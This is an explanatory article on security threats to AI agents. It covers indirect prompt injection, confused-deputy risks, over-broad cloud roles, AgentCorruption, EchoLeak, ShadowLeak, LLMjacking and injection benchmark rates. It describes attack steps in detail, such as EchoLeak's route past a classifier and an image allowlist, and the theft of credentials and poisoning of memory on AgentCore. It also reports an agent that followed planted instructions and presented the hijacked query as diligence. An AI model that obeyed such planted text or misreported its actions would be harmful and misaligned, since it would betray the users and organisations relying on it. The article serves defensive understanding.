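# Cyber-attacks on AI agents, and the security assumptions that AI-driven attack overturns

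## What an AI agent is and how it differs from earlier software

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and accounts so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. On its own it can only write, but when it is connected to a mailbox, a web browser or a computer's command line, the text it writes can send a message, change a record or run a program. Software developers use agents to write and test code, and other people use them for email, calendars and office paperwork.

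Agents matter to computer security for two reasons. First, they act on what they read, and much of it comes from strangers, so whoever controls what an agent reads may gain some control over what it does. Second, attackers use agents to find flaws in other people's software and break into their systems. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes the underlying change as a step from producing content to executing operations. A chatbot's false statement does harm only if somebody believes it, whereas an agent can open a file, retrieve a password or move money before any human reviewer intervenes.

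Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported in August that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Surveys like this tend to give high figures. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35 percent of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology, whereas a survey of senior executives had put the figure for UK firms at 71 percent. The ONS does not count agents separately and may miss tools that employees bring in themselves, but by its count most UK businesses of that size report using no AI, and so have no agents.

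### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can call, from a web search to a command that deletes a file.

In an invented example of this loop, a manufacturer has an agent handle accounts payable, the paying of suppliers' invoices. The agent has four tools, which let it read the supplier mailbox, query a database of suppliers and their orders, send email, and schedule payments. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness or the runtime, surrounds the model. The accounts-payable agent works in the same way as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

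A clerk types a request to process the day's invoices. The harness assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the clerk's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to call the mailbox tool. The harness, which makes all the tool calls, fetches the new mail. In one message, a packaging supplier requests payment of £4,180. The harness appends the message text to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which outputs a request for the supplier's database record. The record contains a bank account and an order for the same amount, and the harness adds it to the prompt. The model then outputs requests to schedule a payment for Friday and email the supplier a confirmation. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the clerk instead of another tool call.

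Engineers call the text the model receives at each step its context. The context can grow a great deal in a long job because, according to Bolin, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Nobody wrote the morning's sequence of steps in advance. If the order had been missing from the database, the model might have written to the supplier to ask about it, or left the invoice for the clerk. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that run computing infrastructure, lists this open-ended choice of tools among the properties that matter for security. Another is that every tool's result returns to the context, where it can influence the next choice. An older invoice program reads a total from a fixed field, compares it with a fixed column and follows a branch its programmer wrote. It might store the supplier's covering note, but the note could not change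 which step came next.

### One stream of text

By the time the payment goes out, the agent's context holds the company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the clerk's request, an email from outside the company and a database record. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

Conventional programs can keep instructions and data apart, though programmers took years to do it reliably. Much business software queries its databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written web form pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can change the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with gaps in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database then treats that text as a value,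 whatever it contains.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025, that a model only predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey the line as if the recruiter had written it. This is called indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent will read so that it follows the attacker instead of its user.

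Developers do try to mark the difference. Bolin explains that every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the item should have. System messages rank above the developer's, and the developer's rank above the user's. Codex also labels tool output as such. Such labels, and training a model to respect them, can make a successful injection less likely, but they don't amount to a boundary because the model still processes the labelled text together with everything else. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), tool outputs typically enter an agent's context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them.

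David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. Pirch and colleagues expect much the same for the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as an untrusted user whom a stranger could persuade to do anything, and rely on the surrounding software for protection. Neither source proves that the problem is permanent, and a future model design might separate trusted from untrusted text. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar systems. All four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

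### An ordinary intrusion

Most of the vocabulary of computer security comes from break-ins that involve no language model. The following one is also invented, and unremarkable.

A firm runs a file-transfer server so that customers can send it large documents. The server's software, which the firm bought from a vendor, contains a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Here, a request malformed in a certain way makes the server run the sender's commands. An attacker writes an **exploit**, a piece of code or a technique that takes advantage of the flaw, and uses it to search the server. The attacker soon finds a configuration file containing the password for the firm's backup program. A password is one kind of **credential**, a secret that proves an identity to a computer system; a cryptographic key is another. The attacker uses the password to log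 in to the firm's cloud storage, and the storage service issues an **access token**, a string of characters that a program presents with each later request in place of the password. Usually, anyone who holds the token has its access until it expires or someone cancels it. The attacker lists the folders and copies the customer records to a rented machine.

The vendor's remedy is a **patch**, an update that removes the flaw. Suppose the vendor released it on 3 March and the firm installed it on 24 March. If the break-in happened on 10 March, the attacker used an **n-day exploit**, an attack on a flaw that has already been disclosed or patched but is still present on the target. The *n* stands for the number of days since the flaw became public. If the break-in happened on 20 February, the flaw was a **zero-day**, one that attackers exploited before the vendor released a patch.

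An attacker could skip most of these steps by targeting the accounts-payable agent, which already has access to the mailbox, the database and the payment system. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password if the right words in an invoice will get the agent to use that access.

### The parts an attacker can reach

Invoices and other incoming text are the most obvious route for an attack, but researchers have described many others. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources by mechanism. It puts 57 under prompt injection and the hijacking of actions, 70 under attacks on tools and the interfaces to them, and 51 under add-ons and the software supply chain. The counts reflect what people have published, so they are a poor guide to how often each attack happens in practice.

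Tools are exposed partly because the model chooses them by reading about them. For each tool, the prompt includes a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it takes. The manufacturer's own programmers wrote the description of the payment tool, but many tools come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Those servers supply their own descriptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a malicious server can describe a harmless tool and run a harmful one. Bolin adds that in Codex, an MCP server can change its list of tools during a session. Bolin also notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

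Add-ons for agents are often skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, and often code, that give an agent a new ability. The manufacturer might install one for handling tax on foreign invoices, and the agent would then work from whatever the skill's author wrote. Online marketplaces offered over a million skills by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. They also explain that a skill describes how to reach a goal but does not fix the steps. The model decides which tools to call as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. Someone who reads a skill before installing it can therefore only partly predict what the agent will do with it.

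An agent can also keep notes from one job to the next. The accounts-payable agent might note that the packaging supplier always splits its invoices in two, and the harness would put that note back into the context next month. OpenClaw and similar agents keep such notes in text files. A false note can do damage long after the email that prompted it is gone. Something similar can happen within a single long job, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the context nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may include a hostile instruction from the original text.

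Like other software, AI agents hold credentials that are worth stealing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, notes that agents use secret keys or tokens to prove their identity to services and to one another. Attackers can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them badly.

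Attackers can also reach an agent through other agents, because one agent's output is often another's input. The same guidance describes a procurement agent, similar to the accounts-payable agent, whose outputs other agents come to rely on without checking. If a second agent at the manufacturer enters new suppliers in the database, the accounts-payable agent will probably accept those entries as true, so fooling the second agent helps an attacker fool the first.

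All of this runs on host software, which consists of the harness, the machine it runs on and the libraries it uses. This software has the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other code. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, between its release in November 2025 and the paper by Pirch and colleagues in May 2026. Five were critical and 41 were of high severity. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may not need to deceive the model.

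### Agents as targets and as attackers' tools

An intruder's agent runs the same loop as the accounts-payable agent. Its goal might be to copy a customer database, and its tools might be a network scanner and a command line. When an exploit fails, the error message is added to the model's context and the model tries something else. Attackers can also build an attack framework, which is software that coordinates one or more such agents through the stages of an intrusion, from the first scan to copying the records.

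Attacks on agents and attacks by agents overlap. A model that can find flaws in a file-transfer server can also look for them in a harness or an MCP server. A model that writes fluent business English can write to a supplier mailbox whether a clerk or another model reads the messages. Zhang and colleagues argue that tailoring a message to each recipient, once slow work for a person, now takes an attacker very little effort, whether the recipient is a human or an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email, a fraudulent message that poses as a genuine one, containing instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. If such an attack works, the victim's agent acts for the intruder from inside the organisation, using the organisation's own credentials.

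The intruder's agent has the same weakness. Much of its information about a target is text from the target's machines, and a defender can plant instructions in that text.

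## Why an agent's access and permissions attract attackers

An attacker who controls an agent can immediately use the accounts it already has access to, whereas a manipulated chatbot can only mislead the people who read its answers.

In 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated what attackers can gain from an agent's access. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, its researchers needed only a person's email address to hijack that person's ChatGPT session and reach the files in their Google Drive. They extracted customer records through agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. They also showed that text in Jira, a system for tracking work requests, could make the coding tool Cursor leak a developer's credentials. The attacks were staged, and Zenity sells security for AI agents, but they worked against widely used products.

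Agents that operate a web browser have especially wide access because people stay logged in to so many sites. Browsers normally stop one website's code from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. This rule does little to contain an agent that reads and clicks on the user's behalf across all of those sites. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity took control of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, by planting a single comment in a thread on X. This attack and a similar one on Claude in Chrome could be used to take over accounts and make unauthorised purchases on Amazon.

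### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

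The customer had no right to access that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, and the compiler was allowed to access it. A program is a **confused deputy** when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

The accounts-payable agent can become one too. A stranger can't schedule a payment from the manufacturer's bank account, but the stranger's email might lead the agent to schedule one. The payment system would then receive a well-formed request with the agent's valid token and make the payment.

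Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would write the output with the customer's permission instead of its own. This works because a compiler's designers know which part of a request names the output file. The remedy is harder to apply to an agent because the clerk's request and the stranger's email are in the same context. The model's next tool call may depend on both, so the harness can't easily determine whose authority the call should carry.

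### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Simon Willison used the term **lethal trifecta** for three features that together make it easy to steal data from an agent: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send information out. Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks* specifies that all three must be present in the same session. The attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, telling the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. If the agent couldn't send information out, it might still follow the instructions and open a confidential file, but the attacker would never see it.

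An agent can leak data through tools that don't seem designed to send it. For example, an agent that can only fetch web pages can put stolen text in the address of a page it requests, and the website's owner can read that text in the server's log.

The accounts-payable agent meets all three conditions every morning. Its four tools expose the following.

| Permission | What an attacker could get from it | Part in the trifecta |
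|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier mailbox | Prices, contracts and past invoices, plus any password-reset links that other services send to that address | Private data and untrusted content |
| Query the supplier database | Suppliers' bank accounts and open orders, which help a fraudster write a convincing false invoice | Private data |
| Send email | Messages to suppliers from the manufacturer's real address | A way out |
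| Schedule payments | Money | None needed |

Suppose a fake invoice tells an agent to look up every supplier's bank details and email them to an "auditor". The agent reads the mailbox, queries the database and sends the message, all of which it does routinely. Even read-only access to the mailbox creates risk, because it exposes the agent to the attacker's text and to password reset links, which could open accounts that nobody meant the agent to use.

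The trifecta covers only data theft, so it's an incomplete test of whether an agent is safe. If the manufacturer removed the email tool, a planted instruction could still make the agent send Friday's payment to the wrong account. That attack needs only a confused deputy with access to money. The manufacturer can't simply withdraw the permissions either, because an agent that pays invoices has to read messages from outsiders and be able to pay them.

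### How agents come to have too much access

The four permissions in the table are roughly the minimum for the job. Many agents have far more than they need, partly because nobody can list their steps in advance. An engineer installing an older invoice program can work out which files and tables it uses, but has to guess which ones an agent will use. A missing permission causes a failed job and a complaint, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble until an attacker finds it.

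Vendors face the same incentive when they choose default settings. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a toolkit for launching agents on Bedrock AgentCore, a platform run by Amazon Web Services. The toolkit automatically created a role, or named set of permissions, for each agent. Each role covered every agent's resources in the customer's account, so one agent could read or alter any other agent's memory. It could also download the packaged software of other agents and of unrelated programs.

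The roles even let an agent with few permissions use those of a program with more. AgentCore's Code Interpreter service runs code for agents, and each interpreter acts under its own role instead of the calling agent's. Because an agent could call any interpreter in the account, an attacker who controlled the agent could look for an interpreter with greater permissions and run code through it, making that interpreter a confused deputy as well.

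AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. But people often put a working prototype into service unchanged. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) calls this an all too common pattern in cloud systems, where someone creates a broad role to get a service running quickly and nobody narrows it afterwards.

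Agents also inherit access from the people who run them. In *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, Smith (2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a company laptop. When the agent needed details of the company's AWS systems, it used the engineer's existing command-line login. The story comes from an early customer of HYPR, which sells a product for controlling agents' identities, but this kind of access is ordinary, because a program that a user starts normally has that user's rights. A senior engineer may never use their right to delete a production database, but an agent running under the same login has that right too.

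An agent that processes invoices at three in the morning can't wait for someone to type in a login code from a phone. Whoever installs it may therefore give it a token that is valid for months, or one that renews itself, and a thief who copies the token can use it for just as long. Temporary credentials reduce the damage from a single theft, but they help less if the attacker can return to the agent for a new set or collect them from another agent nearby. AWS warns that when several agents run on the same instance, meaning the same rented machine, any code there can read the credentials of all of them. An attacker who compromises the weakest agent then has the combined access of the whole group.

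Often no one is watching an agent's account. An employee may notice a strange message in their sent folder, or a colleague may ask about it. An agent doesn't make such checks, and the engineer who set it up may have changed jobs. Agents normally run at odd hours, so the timing of activity is a poor sign of an attack. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends recording every call, setting alarms for unusual commands and reviewing the logs regularly, but these measures depend on someone being responsible for them. AWS did not preview separate identities for individual agents until its re:Invent conference in the week of 2 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

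### AgentCorruption

On 8 October 2026 Zenity's researchers published an attack in which all of this came together. They called it AgentCorruption. It started with one message to one agent on Bedrock AgentCore and ended with access to every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region. (A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world.)

In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests, the sort a customer-support chatbot might use to consult an outside knowledge base. Each AgentCore agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that separates it from other workloads. Inside the microVM is a metadata service, an internal address that the agent can reach but outsiders can't. Software can use this service to collect temporary credentials for the agent's role.

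The researchers asked the agent, in the chat, to fetch the credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The same request worked when the agent had a command-line tool instead. The attack needed no planted document because the attacker was the agent's own user, as any member of the public could be with a public chatbot. The researchers then loaded the credentials onto their own computer and worked directly with AWS (Eswar, 2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*). They no longer needed the agent, so a filter on its conversations would have caught nothing after that point.

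Cornelißen considers only the opening step new. Cloud engineers have known for years that an attacker can get a server to make a request the attacker can't make directly, a technique called server-side request forgery. In 2019 an intruder used it against the bank Capital One, collected a role's credentials from a metadata service and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. That intruder had to find a misconfigured firewall, whereas Zenity's researchers only had to ask the agent.

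The role determined what the researchers could do next, and by default it applied to AgentCore resources across the region. They used it to list all the agents and download their packaged software, including the source code and any secrets stored with it. They could also call internal agents that the owner had never meant to make public, read private conversations between those agents and their users, and retrieve the keys and other secrets that agents use to log in to connected services.

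If the manufacturer had run a public support chatbot and the accounts-payable agent in the same account and region, each with this default role, a stranger using the chatbot could have reached the accounts-payable agent through it. The stranger could have read the clerk's conversations with that agent, given it orders, and possibly retrieved its key to the payment system, even if the manufacturer had carefully filtered the supplier mailbox.

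The researchers also wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to fetch a page under the attacker's control before each answer and do what was written there. Cornelißen points out that a poisoned memory remains after stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours, so a company's staff could go on talking to a compromised agent after the company had shut the intruder out.

#### The dispute with AWS

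Zenity reported the metadata access to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. From 14 February, newly deployed agents used a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires the caller to get a session token through a different type of request before it can get credentials. This blocks tools that can only fetch URLs. An agent with a command line could presumably still make both requests, and AWS still warns that any code in the microVM can read the role's credentials.

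AWS took longer to narrow the default role's permissions. In April it closed Zenity's first report as "informative", and on 22 June Zenity found the permissions unchanged. By 29 September, more than five months after AWS received Zenity's report on the role, they were much narrower. An agent with the default role could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve their secrets from AWS's central store. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change. Unit 42 had reported very similar permissions before Zenity did, on 17 November 2025.

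AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson called the behaviour expected and documented. Eswar reports that AWS also said access from one customer's account to another's requires explicit authorisation. This is a fair defence of part of the design, because software in a virtual machine has to get its credentials from somewhere and the researchers did not break the separation between customers. AWS's best-practice guide also makes customers responsible for controlling permissions and preventing prompt injection.

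AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises that a role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. This rule addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, because an agent with no more privileges than its callers can't give them any new authority. Anyone on the internet can invoke a public chatbot, so under this rule its role should have almost no privileges. A customer who accepted the default role broke the rule without deciding to. The warning in the documentation is a weak defence of that default, since it did not change what the role allowed.

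Spcnet.it knew of no real attackers who had used AgentCorruption and found no entry for it in the CVE list. The number of Amazon customers exposed is unknown because it is not known how many ran public agents with the default role. Google's AI platform had a similar weakness. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed a single edit permission to create a rogue agent there. From one compromised agent, an attacker could take over every other agent in the same project.

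### Stolen access to models

An agent's credentials may be worth stealing even if its data has little value. Agents need to call a language model, and the owner usually pays for each call unless the model runs on the owner's own machines. **LLMjacking** is the use of stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense. The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term and described a case in *LLMjacking* (2024). Intruders broke into a system through an old flaw in a web framework, stole its cloud credentials and checked which AI services they could use with them. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if the thieves ran Anthropic's Claude 2 models up to their usage limits in several regions. This was a worst-case estimate, and the prices are now out of date. Because thieves pay nothing for the model, they can resell access below the official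 price and still make a profit.

Resale works through a proxy, a server that accepts requests from buyers and forwards them with the stolen credentials. The buyers never see the credentials, and the seller can switch to another victim's credentials when one set stops working. In a case made public in January 2025, Microsoft sued a group over such a scheme. Microsoft said the group had collected exposed keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the service's safety controls and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities.

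Stolen model access saves an attacker money and also diverts suspicion. An intruder can run an attack framework on another organisation's account and leave that organisation with the bill. If the model provider detects the misuse, it will trace it to the victim and may suspend the account. The theft may also be harder to notice if the credentials belong to an agent. A chatbot's use of a model depends on how many people are typing, but one long job by an agent can involve hundreds of calls, so a sudden increase may look like normal work.

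An attacker could have used AgentCorruption for this kind of theft either by retrieving stored keys, which might include keys to outside model providers, or by calling the victim's own agents to do the work. Along with the separate identities for agents, AWS previewed a dollar limit on what customers spend on models through Bedrock. Such a limit caps the bill, but a thief who reaches it also stops the owner's agents from working.

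## How text hidden in ordinary content takes control of an agent

Zenity's researchers began the AgentCorruption attack by typing a request into the agent's own chat. The accounts-payable agent takes requests only from the clerk, so an outsider has to put instructions in something the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection.

An attacker plants an instruction in an email, a document or a web page. The agent retrieves that content while working. The model treats the planted text as an instruction and requests a tool call, which has an effect the attacker wanted.

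### A forged invoice

Suppose a fraudster obtains a genuine invoice from the packaging supplier. The fraudster copies it, adds a passage saying that the bank account on file is out of date and payment must go to a different one, and sends it to the supplier mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone. The passage might be in white letters on a white page, so that a person won't notice it but a program will still extract it with the rest of the text. It might also be in plain view among the payment terms.

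The message has no effect until the clerk asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The harness then fetches it and adds its text to the agent's context, just as it would with a genuine invoice. Up to this point the system is working as intended, because the agent's job is to read that mailbox.

The model's next output determines whether the attack works. The context now contains the company's standing instruction to pay the account in the database, the supplier's record with the old account number, and a request in the invoice to pay a new one. No program checks who wrote each of these. The model might request a payment to the old account, write to the clerk about the discrepancy, or request a payment to the new account.

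If the model chooses the new account, it sends the payment tool a request with the fraudster's account number. The harness can check that the request has an amount, a date and a valid account number, and this one has all three. The money leaves on Friday. The model's closing message says it has processed the invoices, so the clerk has no reason to look further.

People fell for forged bank details before language models existed, but a doubtful clerk can phone the supplier. A fraudster also can't practise on the clerk first, whereas anyone can pay to use the model behind a commercial agent and try different wordings on it. David C expects attackers to need this practice and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early warning. A fraudster who practises elsewhere would cause no failed calls at the manufacturer, though the practice would be imperfect without a copy of the manufacturer's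 standing instructions.

The security company Reco tested a similar attack on a sales agent in Salesforce's Agentforce, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its researchers put a fake internal routing note into a potential customer's record, with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent had standing instructions to treat text in records as data, never follow instructions found there, and flag any attempt to insert them. The model ran the query anyway and told the user it was checking for an existing deal to avoid interfering with it, which made the hijacked step look like diligence. The query alone sent nothing outside the company, and one success doesn't show how often the attack works.

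### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Perez and Ribeiro described two aims that year: making a model do the attacker's task instead of its own, and making it reveal its hidden instructions. *EchoLeak* credits the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues, whose *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. An attacker without access to the chatbot could now attack it by planting text in something it would read.

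The name suggests a likeness to SQL injection, and David C has found that many experienced web-security specialists assume the two are much the same. But parameterised queries protect a database even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Engineers have found similar remedies for other old flaws. Some ARM processors, for example, can tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation, which helps against buffer overflows, where input spills into memory meant for something else.

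Language models have no equivalent. Training a model to respect labels and screening incoming text for attacks both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither rules it out. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" misses the many other ways to word the same request.

David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could propose a repair for Tymshare's compiler, but David C argues that developers can only reduce how often a model gets confused and how much harm follows. He says they should assume that anyone who can inject text might use the agent's tools as if they had direct access. He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. These attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and better defaults became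 common only after a decade of breaches.

His argument is about guarantees and leaves open how often attacks succeed. A model could resist 999 injections out of 1,000 and still have no boundary between instructions and data. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what an attacker can reach through the one injection that succeeds.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mailbox, files and chat history and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Only employees can ask it questions, but its searches include mail from outside the company. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot with a single email, an attack they called EchoLeak.

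The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injection. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the researchers worded the instructions as if meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. An email in which one person asks another to do something looks like most office email, so this kind of injection is hard for any classifier to detect.

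Copilot also had to retrieve the email at the right moment. A short message about one subject would match only a few of the questions an employee might ask, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on several common office topics and put the same instructions in each. A question about almost any of those topics could bring the hostile text into the context, alongside whatever internal documents Copilot had found.

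The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers had it include an image in its answer, using that address to point to a server they controlled. Browsers load images automatically, so the request would carry the data to that server.

Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also allowed Copilot's page to load images only from listed domains, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But Microsoft Teams was, and it had a link-preview service that would fetch any address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen data.

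The employee saw an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. No one had to click anything. In an earlier attack that *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, but the attacker got the data only if the user clicked it. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

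#### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done to a widely used product. Aim Security sold protection against such attacks and had a commercial interest in calling EchoLeak the first of its kind.

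Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common type of link from outside content. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly gave organisations ways to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. This may explain a discrepancy in Aim Security's accounts. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, whereas Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* says organisations can make Copilot ignore outside email. That setting would prevent a repeat of the attack, but it would also stop Copilot from answering questions about messages from customers and suppliers.

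These changes closed the routes the researchers had used but did not give the model a way to tell an outsider's instruction from an employee's. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no sign of a public campaign against victims. The following year, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* recorded another Copilot flaw, already fixed, that let outsiders obtain information over a network. Microsoft classed it as command injection.

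### How often attacks on current models succeed

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by giving an agent a set of tasks, planting hostile instructions in the material it reads, and counting how often the attacker achieves their goal, which gives the attack success rate. AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, is an early example. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and measures both outcomes. Measuring the user's task matters because an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing to do anything.

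Anthropic's models improved markedly in 2026 on tests that stay the same from one model to the next. The Decoder reported results from a general test of indirect prompt injection run by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8 percent against Fable 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. The 0.2-point gap between Fable and Mythos may mean very little, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but the fall from 5.5 to 2.0 percent is more substantial.

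Anthropic also tested its models against an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach in response to what the model does. In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). In a test of agents that operate a browser, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios.

Zero in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent would still be consistent with the result at the 95 percent confidence level. They are not a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the test left out. These models are also no longer the newest, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and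 Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Those are the attacks that matter for the accounts-payable agent.

Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results from LivePI, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 10.7 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6 percent against Kimi K2.5, 27.2 percent against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8 percent against GLM-5 and 29.6 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The listing does not give the number of attempts. All five models have newer successors or rivals, so the ranking is a poor guide to which developer is ahead in December.

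#### Why the rates are not comparable

Gemini's 29.6 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent do not establish that Gemini is about fifteen times as easy to hijack. The table shows why, using six rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, all published between February and May 2026. VentureBeat took the first four from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The last two are from LivePI.

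| What the agent was doing | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Operating programs on a screen | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Operating programs on a screen | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Operating programs on a screen | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| All LivePI cases | Not listed | Not listed | 10.7% |
| LivePI group-chat cases only (15 cases) | Not listed | Not listed | 100% |

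Repeated attempts alone raise the attackers' success rate from 17.8 to 78.6 percent, and someone who can send one email can usually send many. The type of work has an even larger effect. With 200 attempts and no extra safeguards, attackers never succeeded in the coding environment but usually succeeded when the agent operated programs on a screen. A company that read only the coding result might trust the same model with a browser or a desktop, where it was much more vulnerable.

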